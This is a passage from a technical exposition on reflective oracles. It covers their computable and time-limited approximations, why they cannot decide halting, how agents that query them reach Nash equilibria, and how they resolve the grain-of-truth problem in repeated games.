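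For estimators, the oracle even guarantees a lead at every large length, which Watson's chain could not. In the problem where y is 1 if Kᵢ's average guess is below 1/2, suppose each Kᵢ is stopped after n log₂ n steps, which exceeds any linear limit for large n. A deterministic program can compute y by listing Kᵢ's runs, which takes fewer than 2ᵏ steps for k = 2n log₂ n and large n. The oracle stores the result at stage k, so an estimator can look up y at a random address of about 12n log₂ n bits. The lookup takes far fewer than n² steps when n is large, and the estimator is almost always right, while Kᵢ's score is at least 2⁻ⁱ/4 at every large n. Relative to this oracle, an estimator with n² steps is therefore better than every linear-time estimator in the sense the post requires.

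## Computable approximations and time-limited versions

An ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers for many finite sets of queries. For the set of all queries, a program can produce approximations that converge to the answers of some reflective oracle, but it can never determine how close its current approximations are. A time limit on the programs makes the set of queries finite again, and the collapse then holds up to that limit.

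### Finite sets of queries as games

Fallenstein and colleagues turn a finite set of queries into a game in which every player chooses 0 or 1, possibly at random. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, where no player can increase their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium probabilities in this game serve as the oracle's answers.

The set of queries must be closed and bounded, whatever the oracle answers. It is closed if the programs in its queries consult the oracle only about queries that are also in the set, and bounded if some number B limits how many calls any of these programs makes. For example, suppose the program N runs a four-query search on its own code. Its possible thresholds are the 15 multiples of 1/16 strictly between 0 and 1, so the 15 queries about N with these thresholds form a closed set with B = 4.

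For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players, which makes 135 for the program N:

- Each query (M, p) has one main player. The probability that this player chooses 1 is the probability that the oracle returns 1 on the query.
- Each main player has B copy players. At equilibrium, a copy player chooses 1 with the same probability as its main player, but independently.
- Each copy player has an auxiliary player, whose only purpose is to keep the copy player's probability equal to the main player's.

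The main player for (M, p) gets a payoff of p for choosing 0. Its expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1 when the copy players' choices replace the oracle's answers. The main player therefore always chooses 1 if this probability is above p and always chooses 0 if it is below p. If the probability equals p, any choice is a best response. These are the conditions for a reflective oracle.

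The copies are necessary because a program may make the same query twice. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, a program that outputs 1 only when both answers are 1 does so with probability x². The game reproduces this by giving the program's main player a payoff of 1 if two separate copy players both choose 1. A single player makes only one choice per game, so using that choice for both answers would give x instead of x².

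A copy player gets 1 if it matches its auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets 1 if it matches the main player and the copy player does not. Let s be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and c the probability that the copy player does. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is c(1 − s) for choosing 0 and s(1 − c) for choosing 1, so choosing 0 pays c − s more. If c were greater than s, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy player would then do the same, so c would be 0, a contradiction. If c were less than s, both would always choose 1, so c would be 1, also a contradiction. So c equals s at every equilibrium.

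For the liar machine, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the copy player chooses 0, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the resulting oracle answers this query 0 or 1 with equal probability, as every reflective oracle must.

The equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. Suppose a machine M makes the query (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning as for the liar machine, this must equal 1/2, so x is √½, or about 0.707. If the machines stop after a fixed number of steps, an ordinary program can still compute such probabilities to as many digits as it needs, because the equilibrium conditions are polynomial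 equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, which general algorithms can solve. The program can then run any machine in the set, using biased coins in place of the oracle.

No finite set covers everything a reflective oracle can do. A predictor that draws a random program and queries the oracle about it may ask about any program, so any closed set containing the predictor must be infinite.

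### Guesses that converge

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses for each answer probability that converges to the right value, but the program does not indicate when the guesses are close.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to a known accuracy. Suppose one could do this for every query with an error of at most 1/3. We could then write a program W that uses it to estimate the probability for the query (W, 1/2), outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and outputs 1 otherwise. W always halts and makes no random choices, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1. The oracle must therefore give a fixed answer about W, which an estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to identify. But W outputs the opposite of that answer, which makes the oracle wrong. The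 liar machine avoids this contradiction because it receives a random answer from the oracle, whereas W estimates the answer's probability without consulting the oracle.

Leike and colleagues list all queries in some order and construct the oracle level by level. A partial oracle at level k covers only the first k queries, and its answer probabilities are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. There are 3 partial oracles at level 1, 25 at level 2 and about 10³⁰ at level 10.

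To test a partial oracle at level k, the program calculates what each machine in the first k queries does within k steps. If the partial oracle returns 1 on a query with probability v, a machine that makes this query in the test receives a 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and a 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where negative values count as zero. Otherwise the machine stops without output, as it does if it runs out of steps or makes a query outside the first k. The test's estimate of how likely a machine is to output 0 or 1 can therefore be too low, but it is never too high for a full oracle whose answers round to those of the partial one.

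A partial oracle passes if it meets the reflection conditions for these understated probabilities. On (M, p), it must return 1 with certainty if M outputs 1 with probability above p in the test, and 0 with certainty if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. The test finishes in finite time because a run of k steps includes at most k coin tosses and oracle calls.

A partial oracle at level k + 1 extends one at level k if none of the earlier answer probabilities changes by more than 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. The program starts at level 1 and repeatedly searches for an extension that passes the test. If there is none, it goes back a level and tries another extension. The search is very slow because a single partial oracle at level 10 can have about 121 million extensions.

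Suppose the liar machine's query is first in the list and the machine takes 20 steps. Up to level 19, the test ends before the machine outputs anything, so any answer probability v is acceptable for this query. At level 20, v must be within 2⁻²⁰ of 1/2. If the program has kept v at 0 until then, the liar machine outputs 1 with probability close to 1 in the test, and the partial oracle fails. Later levels can change v only slightly, so the program has to go back to level 1 and choose a different extension.

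The program cannot return to the same level forever. To show this, Leike and colleagues take a true reflective oracle and round its answers on the first k queries to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The result passes the test. If M outputs 1 with probability above p in the test, it also does so with the true oracle. The true oracle therefore returns 1 with certainty, and rounding does not change this answer. The rounded oracle at each level also extends the one before it, so the tree of partial oracles that pass contains an infinite path. Since each level has finitely many options, the program eventually exhausts those that cannot be extended indefinitely, and its choice at every level becomes final.

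This step assumes that a reflective oracle exists, which Fallenstein and colleagues proved with Kakutani's theorem. We could use the finite games instead. If we stop each machine in the first k queries after k steps, or when it makes a query outside those k, the queries form a finite set that is closed and bounded. Rounding an equilibrium of this set's game gives a path of partial oracles that pass at levels 1 to k. The tree therefore has paths of every finite length, and because it has finitely many options at each level, it must also have an infinite path.

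Once the choices are final, the answer probabilities converge, since all changes after level k add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ. The limit is a reflective oracle. Along the final path, a machine's output probabilities in the test never decrease from one level to the next, and they approach its true output probabilities with the limit oracle. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the test detects this at some level, and the partial oracles at all later levels must return 1 on (M, p). The proof needs the test's margin to be 2⁻ᵏ, as in the later version by Wyeth and colleagues. The margin in the 2016 paper is half as large, so the probabilities in the test could decrease.

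A final choice at level k is within 2⁻ᵏ of the limit, but the program cannot determine which choices are final, because a machine may run for a billion steps before producing the output that shows an early choice was wrong.

Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to step reflective oracles, which have a single cutoff for each machine. They also require that a machine's answer probabilities never increase with the threshold and that at most one threshold among the first k queries has a random answer. If a machine has more than two possible outputs, further conditions ensure that its cutoffs add up to 1.

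Wyeth and colleagues also point out that not all reflective oracles are limit computable, because every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. A shorter argument uses the coin-tossing program C. A reflective oracle can return 1 on (C, 1/2) with any probability, and there are uncountably many probabilities but only countably many programs, so most of these oracles have no program that approximates them.

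### Why a reflective oracle cannot decide halting

Leike and colleagues use the limit-computable oracle, here called O, to prove that no program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Suppose some program H could. Given an ordinary program P, H run with O would output 1 with probability above 1/2 if P halts, and below 1/2 if it does not. A single query to O, asking whether that probability is above 1/2, would then give a fixed and correct answer to whether P halts.

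With answers to halting questions, we could compute O's answer probabilities to a known accuracy. Let g₁, g₂, g₃, ... be the guesses that converge to the answer probability for some query. For each k, we can write an ordinary program that goes through the later guesses and halts if it finds one that differs from gₖ by more than 1/3. If this program never halts, gₖ is within 1/3 of the limit. Because the guesses converge, there is some k for which the program never halts, and we can find one by asking the halting question for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

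We can therefore build the program W from above. W now consults O, but only on halting questions, which have fixed answers. It still makes no random choices and always halts, so the same contradiction follows, and H cannot exist. The proof applies to every limit-computable reflective oracle, so the reflective oracles that store the solution to the halting problem are not limit computable.

This is compatible with the oracle's ability to estimate the output of any halting program, however long it runs, because the oracle's guarantee doesn't cover programs that never halt. The obvious way to find out whether P halts is to query the oracle about a machine that runs P and then outputs 1. If P halts, the oracle returns 1 with certainty. If P runs forever, the machine has no output, and the oracle may give any answer. An answer of 0 therefore proves that P runs forever, but an answer of 1 leaves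 open whether P halts. The oracle can reliably answer whether P halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, since a program can settle this in finite time by running P for that many steps.

Reflective oracles can still do things that ordinary computers can't. For example, a program with a reflective oracle can take any program's code and, with one query at threshold 1/2, return 1 if that program outputs 1, 0 if it outputs 0, and either answer otherwise. No ordinary program can do this and always halt, because a second program could run the first on the second's own code and output the opposite answer. A halting oracle is more powerful than O, since it is enough to compute O's answer probabilities to any accuracy.

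What a program can do also depends on which reflective oracle it has. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if an ordinary program can compute a distribution over sequences to any chosen accuracy, then some program samples from that distribution with every reflective oracle. They leave open whether any other distributions are computable with all reflective oracles.

### Limiting the time of a whole chain

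The fast estimators in the collapse cannot rely on converging guesses, because a binary search based on answers of unknown accuracy gives an estimate of unknown accuracy. An ordinary computer needs a restricted oracle whose answers it can compute outright. It is not immediately clear how to restrict the oracle, and according to a comment on *World-models containing self-models*, reflective oracles "don't have an obvious bounded analogue".

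Limiting each program's running time relative to its own input isn't enough, as the chain of programs U(10), U(1,024) and so on showed. The post *bounded oracle induction* avoids this problem by requiring the oracle to be right about a program only if the program stays within a given time limit t and consults the oracle only about programs with the same limit. In other cases, the oracle may give any answer. The limit can depend on the length of the original input, but it must not grow along a chain of calls.

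The theorem about finite games implies that such oracles exist. A program that runs for t steps can write at most t symbols in a query, so only finitely many queries matter. If we stop every machine after t steps and treat a missing output as 0, these queries form a closed set in which no machine makes more than t calls. An ordinary program can then compute the oracle's answers from an equilibrium of the game. But there are about 2ᵗ⁺¹ queries in binary notation, so even a limit of 100 steps gives a game with roughly 5 × 10³² players.

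### What a time-limited oracle can do

*Bounded Oracle Induction* uses a single query to such an oracle to check whether a logical formula with n variables is satisfiable, that is, whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. The query concerns a machine that picks an assignment at random and outputs 1 if it makes the formula true. If the formula is satisfiable, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, and otherwise it never does. The threshold 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ lies between these values, so the oracle's answer is certain. Satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. With thresholds halfway between multiples of 2⁻ⁿ, a binary search can also count the satisfying assignments exactly in n + 1 queries.

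Chains of calls allow a fast program to carry out very long computations, as long as they need little memory. Suppose a computation needs s bits of memory and halts after up to 2ˢ steps. A program receives the current contents of the memory, carries out one step, writes the new contents into a query about a copy of itself, and returns the oracle's answer. The last program in the chain outputs the result without consulting the oracle, so the oracle's answer about it is correct. It follows that the answer about the program before it is also correct, and so on back to the start.

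Each program in the chain needs time roughly proportional to s, even though the chain may have 2ˢ links. With a suitable polynomial limit, polynomial-time programs can therefore solve every problem that ordinary programs can solve with polynomial memory. This is less than the unlimited oracle can do, because the programs in the chain can't pass on more memory than the limit allows.

*Bounded oracle induction* applies the oracle to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. The probabilities act as prices in a market where programs trade. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. In the post's version, the market is a program that outputs a string of bits, each representing whether a statement is true. It draws a random trader, which specifies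 a condition that the string should meet, then samples from its own output distribution given that condition. This requires the market's own output probabilities, which it estimates by binary search. A small fraction of the time, it outputs uniformly random bits instead, so that no string is too unlikely for the search to estimate its probability accurately.

The post states theorems which together imply that no trader within a given time limit can exploit this market. It also states that the oracle's time limit need only be polynomial in the traders' time limit and the length of the string. It defers the proofs of both results to a follow-up post. Whether the market has all the good properties of logical induction depends on a conjecture. The post also tentatively suggests that the approach could lead to a time-limited version of AIXI, an idealized agent that uses Solomonoff induction to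 choose its actions.

### The part of the collapse that survives

Suppose estimators on inputs of length n can consult an oracle with the time limit n³. Let A be an estimator that runs for slightly less than n³ steps, which leaves time to convert its result into a single bit. A fast estimator can then find A's expected output to within 1/n by binary search, as before, because the program it asks the oracle about runs within the time limit. With this oracle, estimators gain nothing by running for n² or almost n³ steps instead of in roughly linear time. The same is true of bounded-error programs for yes-or-no problems, where the fast program needs only one query per input.

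The oracle gives no such guarantee for programs that exceed the limit, and with enough extra time, slow estimators again do better than fast ones. An estimator with enough time to solve the game can compute all the oracle's answer probabilities, and from these the average guess of any fast estimator. It can therefore solve a problem on which every fast estimator does badly, as with a deterministic oracle.

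Even a slightly higher limit can give a slow program an advantage. In Watson's chain, the slow program S runs the fast program K on an input one step longer than its own. K consults the oracle for length n + 1, whose limit is (n + 1)³ instead of n³. This puts S outside the guarantee of the oracle for length n, so a binary search with that oracle might not find S's expected output. If the chain is long enough, S also has time at the far end to compute the answers that K receives at the start, and can pass the result back as before. S then outperforms K at infinitely many lengths. The collapse therefore requires every estimator to use only the oracle for its own input length.

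## What the collapse means for players in a single game

Players in a game also estimate what other programs will do, but they act on their estimates, and the other programs may be estimating them in turn. This causes trouble even in Matching Pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins a dollar if the choices match and the second player wins it otherwise. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players have unlimited computing power and know each other's source code.

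### Two perfect predictors

Suppose that both players are ordinary deterministic programs, and that each predicts the other's choice and picks the winning reply to it. If both make a move, the game has one definite outcome, and one player loses. If both choose heads, the second player loses, but it would have chosen tails if it had predicted correctly. If the first chooses heads and the second tails, the first player loses, but it too would have chosen tails if it had predicted correctly. The other two outcomes are the same with heads and tails swapped. At least one player must therefore predict wrongly or never make a move.

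Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by allowing mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. But the classical theory doesn't explain how programs that reason about each other would arrive at these probabilities.

With a reflective oracle, two very short programs are enough. Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails:

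A₁ = O(A₂, 1/2) and A₂ = 1 − O(A₁, 1/2).

Each player asks whether the other chooses heads with probability above 1/2. A₁ then chooses the side A₂ is more likely to choose, and A₂ chooses the side A₁ is less likely to choose. If A₂ chose heads with probability above 1/2, A₁ would always choose heads, so A₂ would always choose tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. A₂ must therefore choose heads with probability exactly 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to A₁.

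The pair works like a liar machine split between two programs. Neither player tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle. Its answers to the two players are independent, so each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4 and each player wins half the time.

### An agent that maximizes expected utility

Fallenstein and colleagues also construct an agent for arbitrary decisions. The agent's environment is a program W, which contains the agent and returns an outcome. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first draws a world at random according to the agent's beliefs. For each action a, W(a) runs the same environment with a in place of the agent's own choice. A utility function u assigns each outcome a rational number between 0 and 1.

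Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine E runs W(1) and W(0) once each and outputs

E = flip((u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2),

where flip(v) is 1 with probability v and 0 otherwise. The agent makes a single query about E and takes the answer as its action:

A = O(E, 1/2).

To see why this works, write U₁ and U₀ for the expected utilities of the two actions. Averaging over the runs of E gives

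P(E outputs 1) = (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when U₁ is greater than U₀, in which case a reflective oracle returns 1 and the agent takes action 1. If U₀ is greater, the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the two are equal, the oracle may return either value, and both actions are optimal. Conversely, if the agent always takes an action with the highest expected utility, the oracle's answers on (E, 1/2) meet the reflection conditions.

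Suppose, for example, that action 0 pays $20 and has utility 1, while action 1 pays $15 and has utility 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20.

The query about E compares U₀ and U₁ exactly. Wyeth and colleagues point out that estimating the two utilities by binary search and taking the action with the higher estimate doesn't deal with ties. An agent that keeps searching until one utility is clearly higher never acts if they are equal, and an agent that stops early may choose the worse action if the difference is small. Ties are common in games, because a player who mixes two actions at a Nash equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both.

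With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on. In rock, paper, scissors, this takes two queries. At equilibrium all the comparisons are ties, and the oracle can give each action probability 1/3 by choosing between rock and paper with a fair coin, then keeping that choice over scissors with probability 2/3.

### From one agent to a Nash equilibrium

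An environment can contain several such agents. Let F be a program that takes the actions of n players and returns an outcome. For player i, W(a) runs F with action a for player i and the actions the other players' programs actually choose. This gives each player a machine Eᵢ and a program Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

The code is circular, since E₁ contains the code of A₂, which refers to E₂, which contains the code of A₁. Running it causes no difficulty, because when E₁ runs A₂, A₂ makes one query about E₂ and halts without running E₂.

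Let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). The probabilities form an equilibrium when sᵢ is 1 for every player who expects a higher payoff from action 1 and 0 for every player who expects a higher payoff from action 0. A player who expects the same payoff from both can have any sᵢ. By the calculation for a single agent, these are the reflection conditions for the n queries. The independence of oracle calls matters because players with mixed strategies choose independently of one another.

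In Matching Pennies, let a win have utility 1 and a loss 0. If the second player chooses heads with probability s₂, the first player's machine outputs 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂. The general agent's query therefore gives the same result as asking directly about the other player.

The oracle can also use unequal odds. Suppose that the first player gets 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails, while the second player's payoffs stay the same. The first player expects s₂ from heads and (1 − s₂)/2 from tails, and these are equal when s₂ is 1/3. At equilibrium, the second player must therefore choose heads a third of the time, although its own payoffs are symmetric between heads and tails. The second player is indifferent, so its payoffs give it no reason to choose these odds. The oracle sets them, because with any other odds it would be wrong about one of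 the players.

Any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs fits this scheme, because F can return the list of actions and the utility functions can look up the payoffs. Every reflective oracle gives a Nash equilibrium of the game. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle, because by the extension theorem, any partial oracle that returns 1 with probability sᵢ on each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) extends to a reflective oracle.

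The agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause while the other players' programs stay the same. Fallenstein and colleagues compare the reflection conditions to a test by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, in which an action must remain optimal once the agent learns that it is taking that action. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, tossing a coin passes this test but choosing heads fails, because a player who learns that it is choosing heads should expect the opponent to exploit this.

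Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games with many moves, where players maximize a sum of rewards that gives later rewards less weight. The players choose best responses even after sequences of moves that have probability zero, so their strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because it rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

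### No advantage from thinking longer

On ordinary computers, a player can win at Matching Pennies by having more time. Suppose the second player computes the trillionth decimal digit of π and chooses heads if it is odd. A first player with enough time can compute the same digit and win, while one with too little time has to guess. With a reflective oracle, the first player needs only one query about the second player's program, even if that program computes the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰.

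This is the game-theoretic version of the collapse that *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* describes for estimators, and it holds without any error for the expected-utility agent. If the other players' probabilities are fixed, any program G that takes the agent's place and chooses action 1 with probability g has expected utility gU₁ + (1 − g)U₀. This cannot exceed the larger of U₁ and U₀, no matter how long G runs. The agent gets the larger one with a single query, however long E or the other players would run.

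The same applies when the payoffs are hard to calculate. An exhaustive search of chess would take far too long for any real computer, but it would eventually finish. A machine E can therefore compare two moves using this search, and a fast player with the oracle can play perfectly by comparing its legal moves one after another.

A player may want to know the other players' probabilities as well as its own best action. *Reflective oracles and superationality* notes that a few queries are enough to estimate them. Ten queries give the probability that an opponent chooses heads to within 1/2048. A player who uses this estimate in Matching Pennies loses at most 1/1024 in expected payoff compared with the best response. Both players can do this, and neither can get more accurate results by first running the other for a billion steps.

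However, a player who knows the probability of an opponent's action may still be unable to predict the action. At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player can find out that the other chooses heads with probability 1/2, and still wins only half the time. Running the opponent's program doesn't help, because the simulated opponent makes its own call to the oracle. The answer is independent of the one the real opponent receives, so the simulated and real choices agree only half the time. Repeating the simulation would only confirm the probability of 1/2, so a fast player can predict the next choice no better than a slow one.

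If an opponent's choice is certain, the probability of heads is 0 or 1, so one query reveals the action. The opponent can therefore protect itself against a player with the oracle only by randomizing, not by running a long computation with a fixed result.

### The oracle chooses between equilibria

Many games have several Nash equilibria. Suppose that two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 if they both choose 1, both get 1/2 if they both choose 0, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If the other player chooses 1 with probability q, a player expects q from action 1 and (1 − q)/2 from action 0. The machine E then outputs 1 with probability (3q + 1)/4, which is above 1/2 if q is above 1/3. This gives three equilibria:

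| Oracle's answer to both players | What they do | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | both choose 1 | 1 |
| always 0 | both choose 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 with probability 1/3 | each chooses 1 a third of the time | 1/3 |

Each row shows the outcome under some reflective oracle. The players' code and payoffs are the same in all three rows, so the outcome depends entirely on the oracle. In the second row, each player would prefer that both choose 1, but neither gains by switching alone, and more thinking doesn't change this. The oracle also can't make the players alternate together between 1 and 0, because its answers to them are independent.

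Changing a player's code can change the outcome. If the first player is replaced with a program that always outputs 1, the second player's machine E outputs 1 with certainty, so both players choose 1 and get a payoff of 1 with every reflective oracle. With the second oracle, this one-line program does better than an agent that maximizes expected utility. This is consistent with the result about thinking time, which holds the other players' probabilities fixed. The one-line program does no thinking, and it does better because the second player responds to the different code with different probabilities.

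Classical game theory also does not settle which equilibrium is chosen. The proposal to prefer oracles with Pareto-optimal outcomes would select the first row. But *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* cautions that existing results about such cooperative oracles use a different setting from the usual reflective oracle results.

If a game's only equilibrium is bad, no choice of oracle helps. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3, mutual defection gives each 1/3, a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player then gets 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If 1 stands for cooperation, E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, so every reflective oracle returns 0 and both players defect.

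Players with other code can do better. One example is a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It can match that probability by running a binary search for it and comparing the result with a random number. When two such programs meet, their probabilities of cooperating, p and p′, must satisfy p = ε + (1 − ε)p′ and p′ = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is that both always cooperate. Against an opponent who always defects, the program cooperates with probability only ε.

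### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that the players share one oracle. Suppose in the coordination game, the first player uses an oracle that always returns 1 on both players' queries, while the second uses one that always returns 0. Both oracles are reflective. The first oracle correctly describes what the second player would do if they used it, but they use the other one. So the first player chooses 1, the second chooses 0, and both get nothing.

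Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it "hard to see how" to justify it for real players. Using several oracles doesn't remove the problem. They consider a separate oracle for each player in games where players have different sets of actions, but note that these oracles would have to give consistent answers about one another. Such a set works much like a single oracle in several parts.

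The assumption matters less in some games. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle gives the two players the same answers, and separate oracles do no harm. Separate oracles also do no harm in any other two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because of a classical result that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

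In games like the coordination game, the players need to agree only on the answers to their own queries. These answers are the equilibrium strategies, so players who agree on them have already settled on an equilibrium, as the classical theory assumes. The oracle shows that ordinary programs can have mutually consistent expectations, but it doesn't explain how separate players would come to have the same ones. They could all run the program that approximates a reflective oracle in the limit, but they would first have to agree on details such as the order in which the program lists the queries.

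Wyeth and colleagues suggest settings where sharing an oracle is more plausible. A single agent that predicts both itself and its environment can reasonably use one oracle for both. More speculatively, members of a common culture or the parts of one mind might share something like an oracle. The researchers also observe that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops.

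*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses how agents may behave alike because the same process created them, as with AI systems built from the same base model or organisms with common genes, or because they independently found similar solutions to similar tasks. This similarity could explain why two players expect the same equilibrium in a coordination game. It is much weaker than sharing an oracle, which requires correct answers about every program that halts, including programs unlike any the players have encountered.

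### Players with real time limits

Vanessa Kosoy has studied players that have limited time and no such oracle, and that rely on optimal predictors instead. Roughly, a predictor is optimal for an estimation problem if no other program with comparable limits on time and memory of past computation scores better by more than a vanishing error. In an optimal predictor system, each predictor estimates a quantity that may depend on the code of all the predictors, including its own.

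Kosoy proves that such systems exist by finding a fixed point in a compact, convex set, as in the proof for reflective oracles. The predictors receive a short string of advice, which represents the results of an earlier and possibly very large computation. The points in the set are probability distributions over these strings, so random advice replaces the oracle's random answers.

In the games Kosoy considers, the numbers of players and actions are fixed, but the payoffs depend on a random input x and may be hard to calculate from it. Each player estimates the utility of every action with an optimal predictor and takes the action with the highest estimate. The result is a bounded version of an approximate Nash equilibrium. If a program with a slightly smaller time limit took one player's place, it could do better than that player by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the inputs grow.

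Kosoy also considers players that choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's estimated utility and T is a positive number called the temperature. At T = 0.1, an action with an estimated utility 0.2 higher than another's is four times as likely. With two actions, a player loses at most T in estimated utility compared with always taking the better one. Its probabilities change smoothly with its estimates, even at ties. If all players have the same time limit and T doesn't fall too quickly as the inputs grow, the predictors can use a fixed advice string instead of a random one.

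These players can remain uncertain about facts that more computation would settle, so thinking time matters again. Suppose the second player gets 1 for choosing a certain bit b(x), and the first gets 1 for matching the second player's choice. The second player has enough time to compute b(x), but within the first player's shorter limit the bit is no more predictable than a coin toss. The second player then gets 1 and the first gets 1/2 on average. With a reflective oracle, the first player could include x in a single query about the second player's program and get 1 every time.

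## Players that learn about one another

In the games so far, players knew each other's programs and could query the oracle about them. Players without this knowledge have to learn from experience. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such players in a model where the same game repeats forever and each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after every round and always play a best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

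Even a very small probability is enough. Let w be the prior probability of the opponent's actual strategy ν. Let ξ be the player's overall prediction, which averages the predictions of all candidate strategies, weighted by their probabilities. For every sequence of moves h,

ξ(h) ≥ w·ν(h), so log₂(1/ξ(h)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(h)) + log₂(1/w).

The quantity log₂(1/ξ(h)) is a standard measure of total prediction error, in bits. Over the infinite game, the player's error is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of someone who knew ν from the start. For w = 1/1000, this is about 10 bits. The player therefore cannot keep making large avoidable errors.

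This condition is hard to meet for all players at once, because each player's strategy is a best response to its own prior, and the other players' priors have to include that strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best responses to priors over the class itself.

### Why most classes fail

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that contains best responses to mixtures of its members. Let πₜ be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains πₜ for every t, and π∞, which never defects first. After any defection, every member defects forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first. For example, a patient player's best response to π₁₀ is π₉. Two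 players using strategies in this class either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, breaks this property. The payoffs are the same as in the single Prisoner's Dilemma: 2/3 each for mutual cooperation, 1/3 each for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If a patient player is 90% sure that its opponent is π₅ and gives tit-for-tat the other 10%, its best plan is to cooperate for four rounds and defect in round 5. If the opponent also defected in round 5, it is π₅, and the player keeps defecting. If the opponent cooperated, it is tit-for-tat, so the player cooperates again, accepts one round of retaliation, and gets 2/3 per round from then on.

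No member of the enlarged class follows this plan, because πₜ never returns to cooperation after defecting and tit-for-tat never defects first. Adding such plans to the class doesn't solve the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. A new strategy for one player changes what the other player should expect and therefore the other's best response, which may again lie outside the class. Adding that response then changes the first player's beliefs. The class has to be a fixed point of this process.

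The class of all computable strategies fails because of the diagonal argument. In repeated Matching Pennies, let P be a program that predicts the opponent's next choice from the history. A computable opponent can run P and choose the side to which P assigns a lower probability, so no computable program learns to predict every computable opponent. The same argument applies to programs with a time limit, except that the opponent needs slightly more time than P. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

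### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. They fix one oracle for all players and list all probabilistic oracle machines that read a history and return a move. Some of these machines may run forever, but the oracle completes their output probabilities, so every machine has a well-defined strategy. The list includes all computable strategies.

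For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment that receives the player's actions and returns observations and rewards. If the game and the other players are oracle machines, so is the environment, and a similar list covers all such environments. The remaining step is to show that a Bayesian player's best response is also an oracle machine. The player needs the oracle to predict, evaluate its actions and choose between them.

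To predict the next move a after a history h, the player uses the mixture

ζ(a | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (πᵢ(h)/ζ(h)) · πᵢ(a | h),

where wᵢ is the prior probability of the i-th strategy and πᵢ(h) is the probability that this strategy would have produced the moves so far. A program can find the probabilities for each πᵢ by binary search. It also needs ζ(h), the probability that the mixture itself gave to those moves. In the version by Wyeth and colleagues, the program obtains its own code and queries the oracle about its own predictions for the earlier, shorter histories. It never runs itself, so there is no infinite regress.

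With the usual Solomonoff weights, which add up to less than 1, the right-hand side falls short of a full set of probabilities, and the oracle assigns the rest. The equation becomes an inequality, with ζ(a | h) at least as large as the sum. If we multiply both sides by ζ(h) and write ha for the history h followed by a, we get

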